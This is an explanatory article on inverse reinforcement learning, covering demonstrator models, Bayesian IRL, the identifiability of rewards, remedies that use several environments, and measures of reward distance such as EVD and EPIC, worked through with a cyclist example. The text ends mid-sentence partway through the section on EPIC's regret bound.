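# When inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward far from the true one

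## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function, a rule that scores every step the agent takes, from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour with a high total score. The agent observed in IRL, human or simulated, is called the demonstrator. The reward it actually pursues is the true reward, and the reward that IRL infers is the recovered reward. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the recovered reward can be far from the true one even when it reproduces the recorded behaviour.

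The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward the agent is optimising. Economists had already studied a very similar problem for years under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find nearly the same mathematics in each. The largest published application of IRL they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations from that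 reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and dynamics $\tau$, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. It also has a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which scores the step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A full definition adds a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

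A cyclist is at a fork on the way home. She can choose the road, which takes two steps and is safe, or a muddy track, which takes one step but has a 20 per cent chance of landing her in a ditch. From the ditch she needs one more step to get home. Arriving home is worth 10 and ends the ride, landing in the ditch is worth −10, and everything else is worth 0. $\gamma$ is 0.9.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state a probability for each action. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows $\pi$. The Q-value is the same quantity for an agent that first takes a particular action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards:

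$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr).$$

Here $\tau(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, so the sum is an average over the possible next states. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value for an agent that behaves as well as possible after taking $a$. For the cyclist, the road has $Q^* = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the track has $Q^* = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-10 + 0.9 \times 10) = 7.8$, so the road is optimal by a margin of 1.2.

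### The inverse problem and its two purposes

IRL reverses that calculation by inferring a reward from choices. The observer knows the states, the actions, the dynamics and usually the discount factor, and has a set of demonstrations from which to infer $R$. The demonstrations are sequences of states and actions, $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots$, with no rewards recorded. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that the missing rewards make the problem inverse. An observer of the cyclist knows the map and the odds of falling into the ditch, sees her take the road, and must infer how much she minds falling in.

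Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward instead of copying actions partly because a policy is brittle. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follow Russell in arguing that a slight change in the environment, for instance in how noisy the dynamics are, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and a planner can compute a new policy from it. Writing the reward by hand is also harder than it looks. In their example of a car merging onto a congested freeway, a designer might give +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the nearest car and −1 for each that does the opposite. This reward captures one part of a safe merge but omits the distance to the cars in front and behind.

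In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave two reasons to infer a reward. One is to learn a skill from an expert, which researchers call apprenticeship learning. The other is to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising.

For the first use, the recovered reward is only a means of producing a policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm's policy performs close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function".

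For the second use, the reward is itself the result, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require it to capture the demonstrator's intentions as faithfully as possible. Suppose the council wants to know whether to fence off the ditch. The cyclist enjoys the scenery on the road under one recovered reward and dreads the ditch under another. Both rewards imply the same choice at the fork, so both pass a test against her riding, but only the second gives the council a reason to build the fence.

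This second use also brought IRL into AI safety. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans explain that IRL is attractive because nobody can observe human values directly, but records of human behaviour are plentiful, and in principle any of them is evidence of those values, without people having to label examples. Russell and others have therefore proposed IRL as a way for AI systems, including ones that may one day be far more powerful than any person, to learn human values. If the recovered reward were wrong, such a system would pursue the wrong goals.

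### Linear rewards and atomic features

A reward function on an MDP of any size is an enormous table, and a few demonstrations cannot fill it in entry by entry. Most IRL algorithms shrink the problem, as Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe, by assuming that the reward is linear in features that the modeller chose beforehand:

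$$R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k = w^\top\phi.$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ is a number that describes a step, and each weight $w_i$ is how much the demonstrator cares about that feature. The modeller supplies the basic properties, called atomic features. The cyclist example has two, "arrives home" and "lands in the ditch", each equal to 1 when true and 0 otherwise, with weights 10 and −10. IRL then has to infer only these two weights. Arora and Doshi report that the pilot's preferences ranged over 24 features in the helicopter experiments that first drew wide attention to IRL.

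When the reward is linear in the features, a policy's value is the weights times its expected feature counts, which are the discounted totals of each feature it accumulates. Always taking the road gives the cyclist a count of 0.9 for home and 0 for the ditch. Always taking the track gives 0.98 for home (0.8 at once, plus 0.2 × 0.9 by way of the ditch) and 0.2 for the ditch, so its value is $10 \times 0.98 - 10 \times 0.2$, which is 7.8 again. Any policy with the same feature counts as the demonstrator earns the same true reward, whatever the weights are. An apprentice can therefore do well without learning the weights, provided that the true reward is linear in the chosen features.

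### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from actions, the modeller must assume a rule by which a reward produces actions. This rule is the demonstrator model, which some papers call the "behavioural model". Skalse and Abate count three standard demonstrator models, and people's behaviour departs from all three.

The oldest takes the demonstrator to be optimal. She gives positive probability only to actions that are best in the current state:

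$$\pi(a\mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

Under this model, a single ride along the track completely rules out the reward of 10 and −10. But the ride may have resulted from a lapse of attention, so most later work allows for noise.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled optimal value:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

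The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the cyclist picks the better action. She takes the road on 77 per cent of rides at $\beta = 1$, on 97 per cent at $\beta = 3$, and on about half near $\beta = 0$. Every action has a nonzero probability, and larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, puts the randomness into the goal itself. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random:

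$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen under $\pi$, $H$ is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum again has an exponential form, but with "soft" values in place of the optimal ones:

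$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\text{soft}}(s')\bigr),$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\right),$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\left(\left(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)\right)/\alpha\right).$$

The last two models are easy to confuse because both choose actions with probability exponential in their value, but they value the future differently. A Boltzmann-rational cyclist rates each option as if she will act perfectly from the next step on. A maximum causal entropy cyclist expects to keep choosing randomly, and she values a state with several good actions more than a state with only one. The two models agree at the fork as described because the cyclist has no further choices to make. If the road then splits into two equally good lanes, its optimal value is still 9, and at $\beta = 1$ the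 Boltzmann-rational cyclist still takes it 77 per cent of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, its soft value rises to about 9.6, and the maximum causal entropy cyclist takes it 86 per cent of the time.

Skalse and Abate defend this taste for randomness as psychologically plausible, since a person with limited attention may well prefer a plan that survives mistakes, such as a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections to miss. In Kang's reading, which is the economists' version of the model, the agent has no taste for randomness but feels a private whim for or against each action at each moment, which the observer cannot see. If the whims follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with the right scale, the choice probabilities are identical under both accounts, and no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

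Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to fit this model, which they call the most popular formulation of IRL. The procedure starts with a guess at the weights and computes the soft policy for it. It then raises the weight of any feature with a higher count in the demonstrations than under the policy, and lowers the weight of any feature with a lower count. For example, if the real cyclist ends up in the ditch less often than the fitted one, the weight on the ditch goes down. The procedure recomputes the policy and adjusts the weights again until the counts match. For a linear reward, this also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, if there are enough of them.

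### The Bayesian version

Fitting of this kind ends in a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information for one answer, and they put a probability on every candidate reward instead. Write $D$ for the observed pairs $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$. By Bayes' theorem the posterior, the probability of a reward after seeing the data, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

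$$P(R\mid D) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta Q^*(s_i,a';R)\right)}}_{\text{likelihood}}\;\times\;\underbrace{P(R)}_{\text{prior}}.$$

The likelihood is the probability that a demonstrator with reward $R$ would have acted as this one did. It is a product with one factor for each observed action, given by the Boltzmann-rational formula, where $\beta$ (Ramachandran and Amir's $\alpha$) represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, which Ramachandran and Amir assume. They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and is not still exploring.

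The prior is what the observer believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between two bounds for an observer with no opinion about the reward. If most states probably have little reward, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior concentrated near zero. For planning problems, where a few goal states have a large reward and the rest have almost none, they suggest a Beta distribution concentrated at both ends of its range.

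To see the formula at work, let the observer of the cyclist consider just two rewards, equally likely at the start. Home is worth 10 in both, but the ditch costs 10 in one and nothing in the other. If the ditch costs nothing, the track is worth 9.8 against the road's 9, and at $\beta = 1$ she takes the road only 31 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent if it costs 10. Three rides along the road multiply the odds by about 2.5 each time, and the probability that she minds the ditch goes from 50 to 94 per cent. The value of the road is 9 under both rewards, so the numerators are equal and all of the evidence comes from the denominators, from what she passed up. (Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominators into a constant $Z$, but they change with $R$ and have to stay in.)

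With realistic numbers of states, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a random walk through the space of rewards, which needs only the ratio of the probabilities at neighbouring points. The mean of the samples serves both purposes of IRL, because it is the estimate of the reward with the smallest expected squared error, and they prove that its optimal policy loses the least value in expectation. The single most probable reward is a poorer summary because the posterior typically has several separate peaks. Bayesian IRL requires a lot of computation, and Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that it had worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs, while methods in the maximum causal entropy family had worked on simulated robots with continuous controls.

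Both the posterior and the single fitted reward are conditional on what the modeller puts in, and four of those inputs can be wrong:

- the data, meaning the pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ themselves;
- the demonstrator model, which in the posterior is the exponential rule and its $\beta$;
- the dynamics, which do not appear in the formula by name but enter every $Q^*$;
- the features, which decide what rewards the prior can range over in the first place.

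## Checking what the demonstrations can determine

Even if the modeller has the right demonstrator model, dynamics and features, and unlimited demonstrations reveal the demonstrator's exact policy, many different rewards can fit that policy. In the plainest example, from Ng and Russell (2000), the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy earns the same total and is optimal, and the reward fits any behaviour. A reward that gives the demonstrator one point for each action she takes and nothing for any other also fits without explaining anything. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes how Ng and Russell avoided such cases by choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most widely from the alternatives. This rule selects a reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the modeller and is not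 evidence about the demonstrator.

### Three changes that keep the ranking of policies

Two rewards can look nothing alike and still rank every policy in the same order. One way to produce such a pair is potential shaping, which adds to each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, as long as it is zero where an episode ends. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. If the cyclist's ditch has a potential of about 11.1 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for landing in the ditch changes from −10 to 0, because 0.9 × 11.1 is about 10. The reward for getting home from the ditch changes from 10 to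 −1.1. The track is still worth 7.8 and the road 9. Anyone who looked only at the new reward for landing in the ditch would wrongly conclude that the cyclist does not mind falling in.

Next-state redistribution changes the rewards across the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their expected value the same. It can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like a change from pounds to pence.

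Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment with finitely many states and actions and every state reachable, two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. The "only if" part follows from the form of a policy's value, which is the sum, over all possible steps, of how often the policy takes the step times the step's reward. Two such linear sums can order every policy the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling supplies the multiple, and shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that add the same constant to every policy's value.

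The full ranking of policies matters because a learning algorithm often stops before it finds the best one, and the order of the suboptimal policies then determines what the agent does. The distances between rewards in the next section therefore build on these equivalences.

### What each demonstrator model reveals

A demonstrator who makes mistakes gives away more than one who makes none. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the ratio of two choice probabilities shows how much better one action is than the other:

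$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = \beta\left(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\right).$$

The cyclist takes the road on 77 per cent of rides at $\beta = 1$, and the logarithm of 77/23 is 1.2, which is the margin between the road and the track. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known $\beta$ determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and that the same is true of a maximum causal entropy policy with a known $\alpha$. An observer who does not know $\beta$ also cannot determine the reward's scale, because doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same choices. Whether or not the observer knows $\beta$, the recovered reward ranks every policy correctly in the environment of the demonstrations.

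An optimal cyclist takes the road every time, which shows that the road is better but not by how much. If home is worth 10, any ditch penalty above 4 fits her rides equally well. If there were a third way home that she also never took, her rides wouldn't show which of the two rejected ways was worse. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, we can assign any value to each state and then set the rewards so that the demonstrator's actions attain those values exactly and every other action falls short by any amount we choose. Changing the rewards this way preserves the optimal policies but can reorder all the others. The optimality model also leaves the reward much less constrained in states that an optimal demonstrator avoids, whereas a noisy demonstrator eventually visits every reachable state.

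None of this is a problem for someone who wants only an optimal policy for the same environment. Even under the optimality model, the demonstrations determine enough about the reward to find such a policy, provided the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best.

### Why the ambiguity matters in a new environment

An action leads to X or Y with probability 0.5 each. The true reward on arrival is 2 at X and 0 at Y, and nothing further happens. If the two rewards are swapped, the action is still worth 1, so all three demonstrator models predict the same behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish the true reward from the swapped one.

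Then the odds change, and X has probability 0.9. The risky action is now worth 1.8 under the true reward but only 0.2 under the swapped one. If a safe action worth 1 is also available, an agent that plans with the swapped reward takes it and loses the 0.8 it would have gained, on average, by taking the risky action.

Redistributing reward between X and Y can change the action's value far more than the swap does. Rewards of 124.75 at X and −122.75 at Y still average 1 in the original environment, but they make the action worth 100 in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics of the two environments differ, for any expected value, some reward fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. Their theorem relies on rewards of unlimited size. If the modeller knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 2, the action's worth in the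 new environment can only be between 0.2 and 1.8, and the swapped reward is the worst case. A bounded prior therefore gives some protection, but not enough to settle the choice here.

Potential shaping, by contrast, preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, but only for the discount factor used to construct it. For example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.77$ might be given the shaped reward under which falling into the ditch carries no penalty. The road is still better under the true reward, at 7.70 against 7.54, but the track is better under the shaped reward, at 7.83 against 7.70.

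Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the three standard demonstrator models can guarantee that a recovered reward keeps the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor change, even when the model is exactly right. Only the starting state can change safely. This is awkward for the main argument for inferring rewards at all, which was that a reward still applies when the environment changes. (The same redistribution does damage when the modeller gets the dynamics of the original environment wrong, a problem with a section of its own below.)

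### Demonstrations from several environments

The most thoroughly studied remedy is to watch demonstrators with the same reward in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues begin by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward on states and actions has $nk$ entries. The policy supplies only $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, so $n$ numbers are missing, one per state. Those numbers turn out to be the demonstrator's values. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, pick any function $v$ of the state, and exactly one reward both fits her policy and has $v$ as its soft value:

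$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

A second environment, with different dynamics or a different discount factor, gives a second equation of this form with its own unknown values. The reward on the left is the same in both, so the right-hand sides must be equal, which gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the method as failing when shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward.

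*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the environments differ enough. The test stacks the equations for all actions into a single matrix with two columns per state. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent columns) is $2n-1$, one less than the maximum. This means that adding constants must be the only way to change the two sets of values while still satisfying the equations. The matrix contains only dynamics and discount factors, so a modeller can run the test before collecting any demonstrations. If the environments differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to whether the actions differ enough in where they lead.

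The cyclist example shows how a second environment helps. Suppose that only two weights matter, $h$ for getting home and $d$ for the penalty of ending in the ditch. She takes the road 77 per cent of the time, which gives the equation $0.2d - 0.08h = 1.2$. Both $h = 10, d = 10$ and $h = 0, d = 6$ satisfy it. After heavy rain, half of all rides along the track end in the ditch, and she takes the road 98.9 per cent of the time. This gives a second equation, $0.5d - 0.05h = 4.5$, and only $h = 10, d = 10$ satisfies both.

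The example also shows that the inferred reward is sensitive to measurement error. An observer who measures 98 per cent after rain instead of 98.9 will infer that home is worth 5.9 and the ditch carries a penalty of 8.4. Cao and colleagues warn that even when a pair of environments determines the reward in principle, small errors in the estimated policy may lead to large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank is very sensitive to errors in the estimated dynamics, and derive a separate condition for that case.

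The remedy assumes that the demonstrators share one reward, follow the maximum causal entropy model with a known $\alpha$, and act under dynamics and discount factors that the modeller knows. Both papers also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the next state, which rules out next-state redistribution by definition. If the reward does depend on the next state, the transition probabilities have to vary across demonstrations. In the X and Y example, suppose that the demonstrator's choices between the safe and risky actions reveal the value of the risky one. Demonstrations at the original probabilities then show that the two rewards add up to 2. Demonstrations at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 show that the risky action is worth 1.8 there, and only the true rewards satisfy both conditions.

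Rolland and colleagues prove that demonstrations never fully determine the reward, however many environments they come from, if the state includes a variable the agent cannot affect, such as the weather or the stock market. An investor may feel gloomy whenever the market falls, but if the investor cannot move the market, their choices will not reveal the feeling. This gap is often harmless, because a part of the reward that no action can affect does not change which action is best. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits the demonstrations in two environments is certain to give an optimal policy in a particular third one.

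### Choosing the environments

A modeller who can alter the environment can create useful variation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagined an experimenter who rearranges a maze between demonstrations. If the experimenter can present any environment, a few environments are enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. If the choice is limited, a greedy rule that always picks the environment that adds the most information comes close to the best possible result.

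Their demonstrator was perfectly optimal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a noisy demonstrator and a limited number of demonstrations. In each round, the modeller chooses the dynamics for the next demonstration from a fixed list. In a warm-up phase, the method goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the dynamics under which the demonstrator's policy would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

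After the warm-up, the loss in the worst of the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar rate for the squared error in the reward's weights under one fixed set of dynamics, but their measure of error ignores any part of the reward that does not affect behaviour under those dynamics. With active choice, the rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the listed dynamics can reveal. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. Dynamics outside the list add an extra error wherever they depend on a part of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations from the list cannot reduce this error.

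The first experiments used random MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 dynamics. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, choosing among them made no difference. When they differed unevenly, choosing helped a good deal. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the loss in the worst of 1,000 environments that the method had never seen:

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Worst loss |
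|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 0.136 |
| An earlier method of designing environments | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.244 |

In a second test, with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations with the mazes taken in turn. Active choice often picked mazes where no goal could be reached. These mazes are informative because a demonstrator who cannot reach a goal and wanders at random shows that all the non-goal squares are equally good to her.

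The version without the warm-up did best in both tests, although the proof requires the warm-up. The guarantees also need a reward that is linear in known features of the state and action, and a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known level of randomness. If the assumed level is wrong, the error grows with the demonstrator's suboptimality. All the experiments used small environments with exact dynamics, so the method's performance on a real robot is an open question.

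### Restricting the reward

Often the modeller has only one environment and cannot change it. The missing information then has to come from assumptions about the reward itself.

One common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that a maximum causal entropy policy then determines the reward up to a constant if and only if shaping with every non-constant potential produces a reward that depends on the action. Informally, the actions must differ in where they lead. In the X and Y example, the assumption does not help if every action reaches X and Y with equal odds. If another action leads to X for certain, a demonstrator with the true reward prefers it and one with the swapped reward avoids it, so the demonstrations distinguish the two rewards. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition applies when using two demonstrators who differ only in their discount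 factors, so both remedies fail in the same environments.

Adversarial IRL relies on this restriction. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of the current policy, then splits the classifier's score into a potential and a reward that is meant to transfer. Kang shows that shaping leaves this split ambiguous unless the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

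Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state instead. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, at a known cost. A maximum causal entropy policy then determines all the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent, which is true as long as the environment stays the same. If the assumed reward is wrong, the recovered reward differs from the true one by a shaping term averaged over the old dynamics, and that term no longer cancels under new dynamics.

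Assuming sparsity, meaning that few steps carry any reward, helps less than it seems to. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably sparse and the algorithm returns a sparse reward whenever one fits the data, the data only need to distinguish the sparse rewards from one another. In the X and Y example, the data don't do this. The true reward and the swapped reward each have a single nonzero entry, so sparsity rules out the compromise of 1 at both places but leaves both of these rewards possible.

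### Averaging the rewards that fit

Without further data or assumptions, the modeller can still choose among the fitting rewards in a principled way. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the average of them all, which they call the centroid. They argue that picking any reward that fits is too optimistic, and that guarding against the worst one is too cautious and hard to compute. Planning with the average reward gives the policy with the smallest average loss over the fitting rewards.

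The set of fitting rewards is unbounded, so the average depends on where the modeller cuts it off. The usual cut is Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior, with every entry between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior is not neutral, because it can make some policies more probable than others before any data arrive. They bound the values of states and the margins between actions instead, which removes the bias in the original environment, and the average then has a very simple form. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator who can reach every state, up to scale and a constant, it is

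$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s).$$

So the centroid rewards actions because the demonstrator often takes them. This is safe in the original environment, because the policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward, provided that the demonstrator model is right. In other environments, it amounts to imitating the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid on a 10 by 10 grid in which, after the demonstrations, each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policies still tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions.

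For the cyclist at $\alpha = 1$, the centroid assigns −0.26 to taking the road and −1.46 to taking the track. If the council fences off the ditch, the track becomes a safe one-step ride worth 10, compared with 9 for the road. The road still scores 1.2 higher under the centroid, because none of the centroid's entries refers to the ditch.

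## Measuring how far a recovered reward is from the true one

In a simulation, the modeller chooses the true reward, generates demonstrations from it, and can compare it with the reward the algorithm recovers. The result of the comparison depends heavily on how the modeller measures the difference. Suppose an agent has one state and three actions, each of which returns it to that state. The true rewards for the actions are (2, 1, 0). One algorithm recovers reward A, (2, 0, 1), and another recovers reward B, (200, 100, 0). A identifies the best action correctly but swaps the other two, while B is the true reward in different units.

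The obvious measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. By this measure, A is 1.4 from the true reward and B is 221, so A looks far better even though it is the one with the mistake. Two rewards can also be close together but rank actions in opposite orders. For example, (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (−0.02, −0.01, 0) are only 0.04 apart. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that both problems arise for any reward under which some policies are better than others. Multiplying such a reward by a large positive number moves it as far as we like without changing how it ranks policies, and shrinking it brings it as close as we like to its own negative, which ranks them in reverse.

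### Expected value difference

The usual yardstick in IRL compares behaviour instead of rewards. The expected value difference (EVD) is the true value lost by acting optimally for the recovered reward instead of the true one:

$$\text{EVD} = J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}).$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\hat R$ is the recovered one, $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the reward in its subscript, and $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted true reward from following $\pi$ from the start. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits expected value difference (EVD) to a 2011 paper by Levine, Popović and Koltun. The modeller finds an optimal policy for each reward and scores both policies with the true reward. The two rewards can therefore have quite different functional forms, which is why *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EVD.

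Some papers report a "stochastic EVD" (expected value difference), which scores the policy that the algorithm returns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) treats a low stochastic EVD as evidence of a good policy and a low EVD as evidence of a good reward.

Even that evidence is narrow, because EVD evaluates one optimal policy in one environment. A and B both have an EVD of 0, since the first action is best under both. If the first action becomes unavailable, B's EVD stays at 0, but an agent optimizing A takes the third action, the worst one left, and loses 1 per step relative to the best remaining action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A's EVD is then 10, the full difference in return between the best and worst remaining choices.

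*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case to argue that testing a reward by the policy it produces gives false positives. The test also gives false negatives, because in large problems the policy comes from reinforcement learning, which may fail to optimise a good reward. A high EVD therefore does not show whether the problem lies in the reward or in the reinforcement learning.

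One partial remedy is to compute EVD again in a transfer environment, which differs from the one used for the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) did this in a new world with no demonstrations. Each new environment tests only one more optimal policy, so the modeller still has to think of an environment where the recovered reward leads to a poor policy.

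EVD is also in the units of the true reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that multiplying the true weights by a constant can make the EVD any size without changing which policies are optimal. Dividing EVD by the gap between the best and worst policies' values removes this dependence on scale. EVD can also depend on how the planner breaks ties, as with the all-zero reward, for which every policy is optimal.

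### EPIC: removing shaping

To find A's mistake without guessing which action will disappear, we have to compare the rewards themselves and ignore the differences that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) does this in two steps. The first removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for leaving state $x$ by a random action to a random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. (The modeller chooses the distributions of actions and states.) The standard form is

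$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

If shaping raises the potential of $s$ by 1, every reward for leaving $s$ falls by 1, and so does their average, so the two changes cancel. A change in the potential of $s'$ also cancels, and the last term removes any constant.

The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

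$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

This step also removes positive scaling, which doesn't affect correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. With a single state, the first step subtracts the average, so the true reward becomes (1, 0, −1), A becomes (1, −1, 0) and B becomes (100, 0, −100). A's correlation with the true reward is 0.5, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.5, while B's correlation is 1, which gives a distance of 0.

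The standard form of EPIC does not use the dynamics, so it is suitable for an environment the modeller has not seen yet. Gleave and colleagues show this with two rewards for a small grid. Both rewards have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, which is to walk along the middle row. When the agent may slip, one of the rewards makes a detour along the top row worthwhile, because a slip could drop the agent off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but comparing their optimal policies on the grid without slipping shows no difference.

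Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the true value lost by using one policy in place of another. For the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward,

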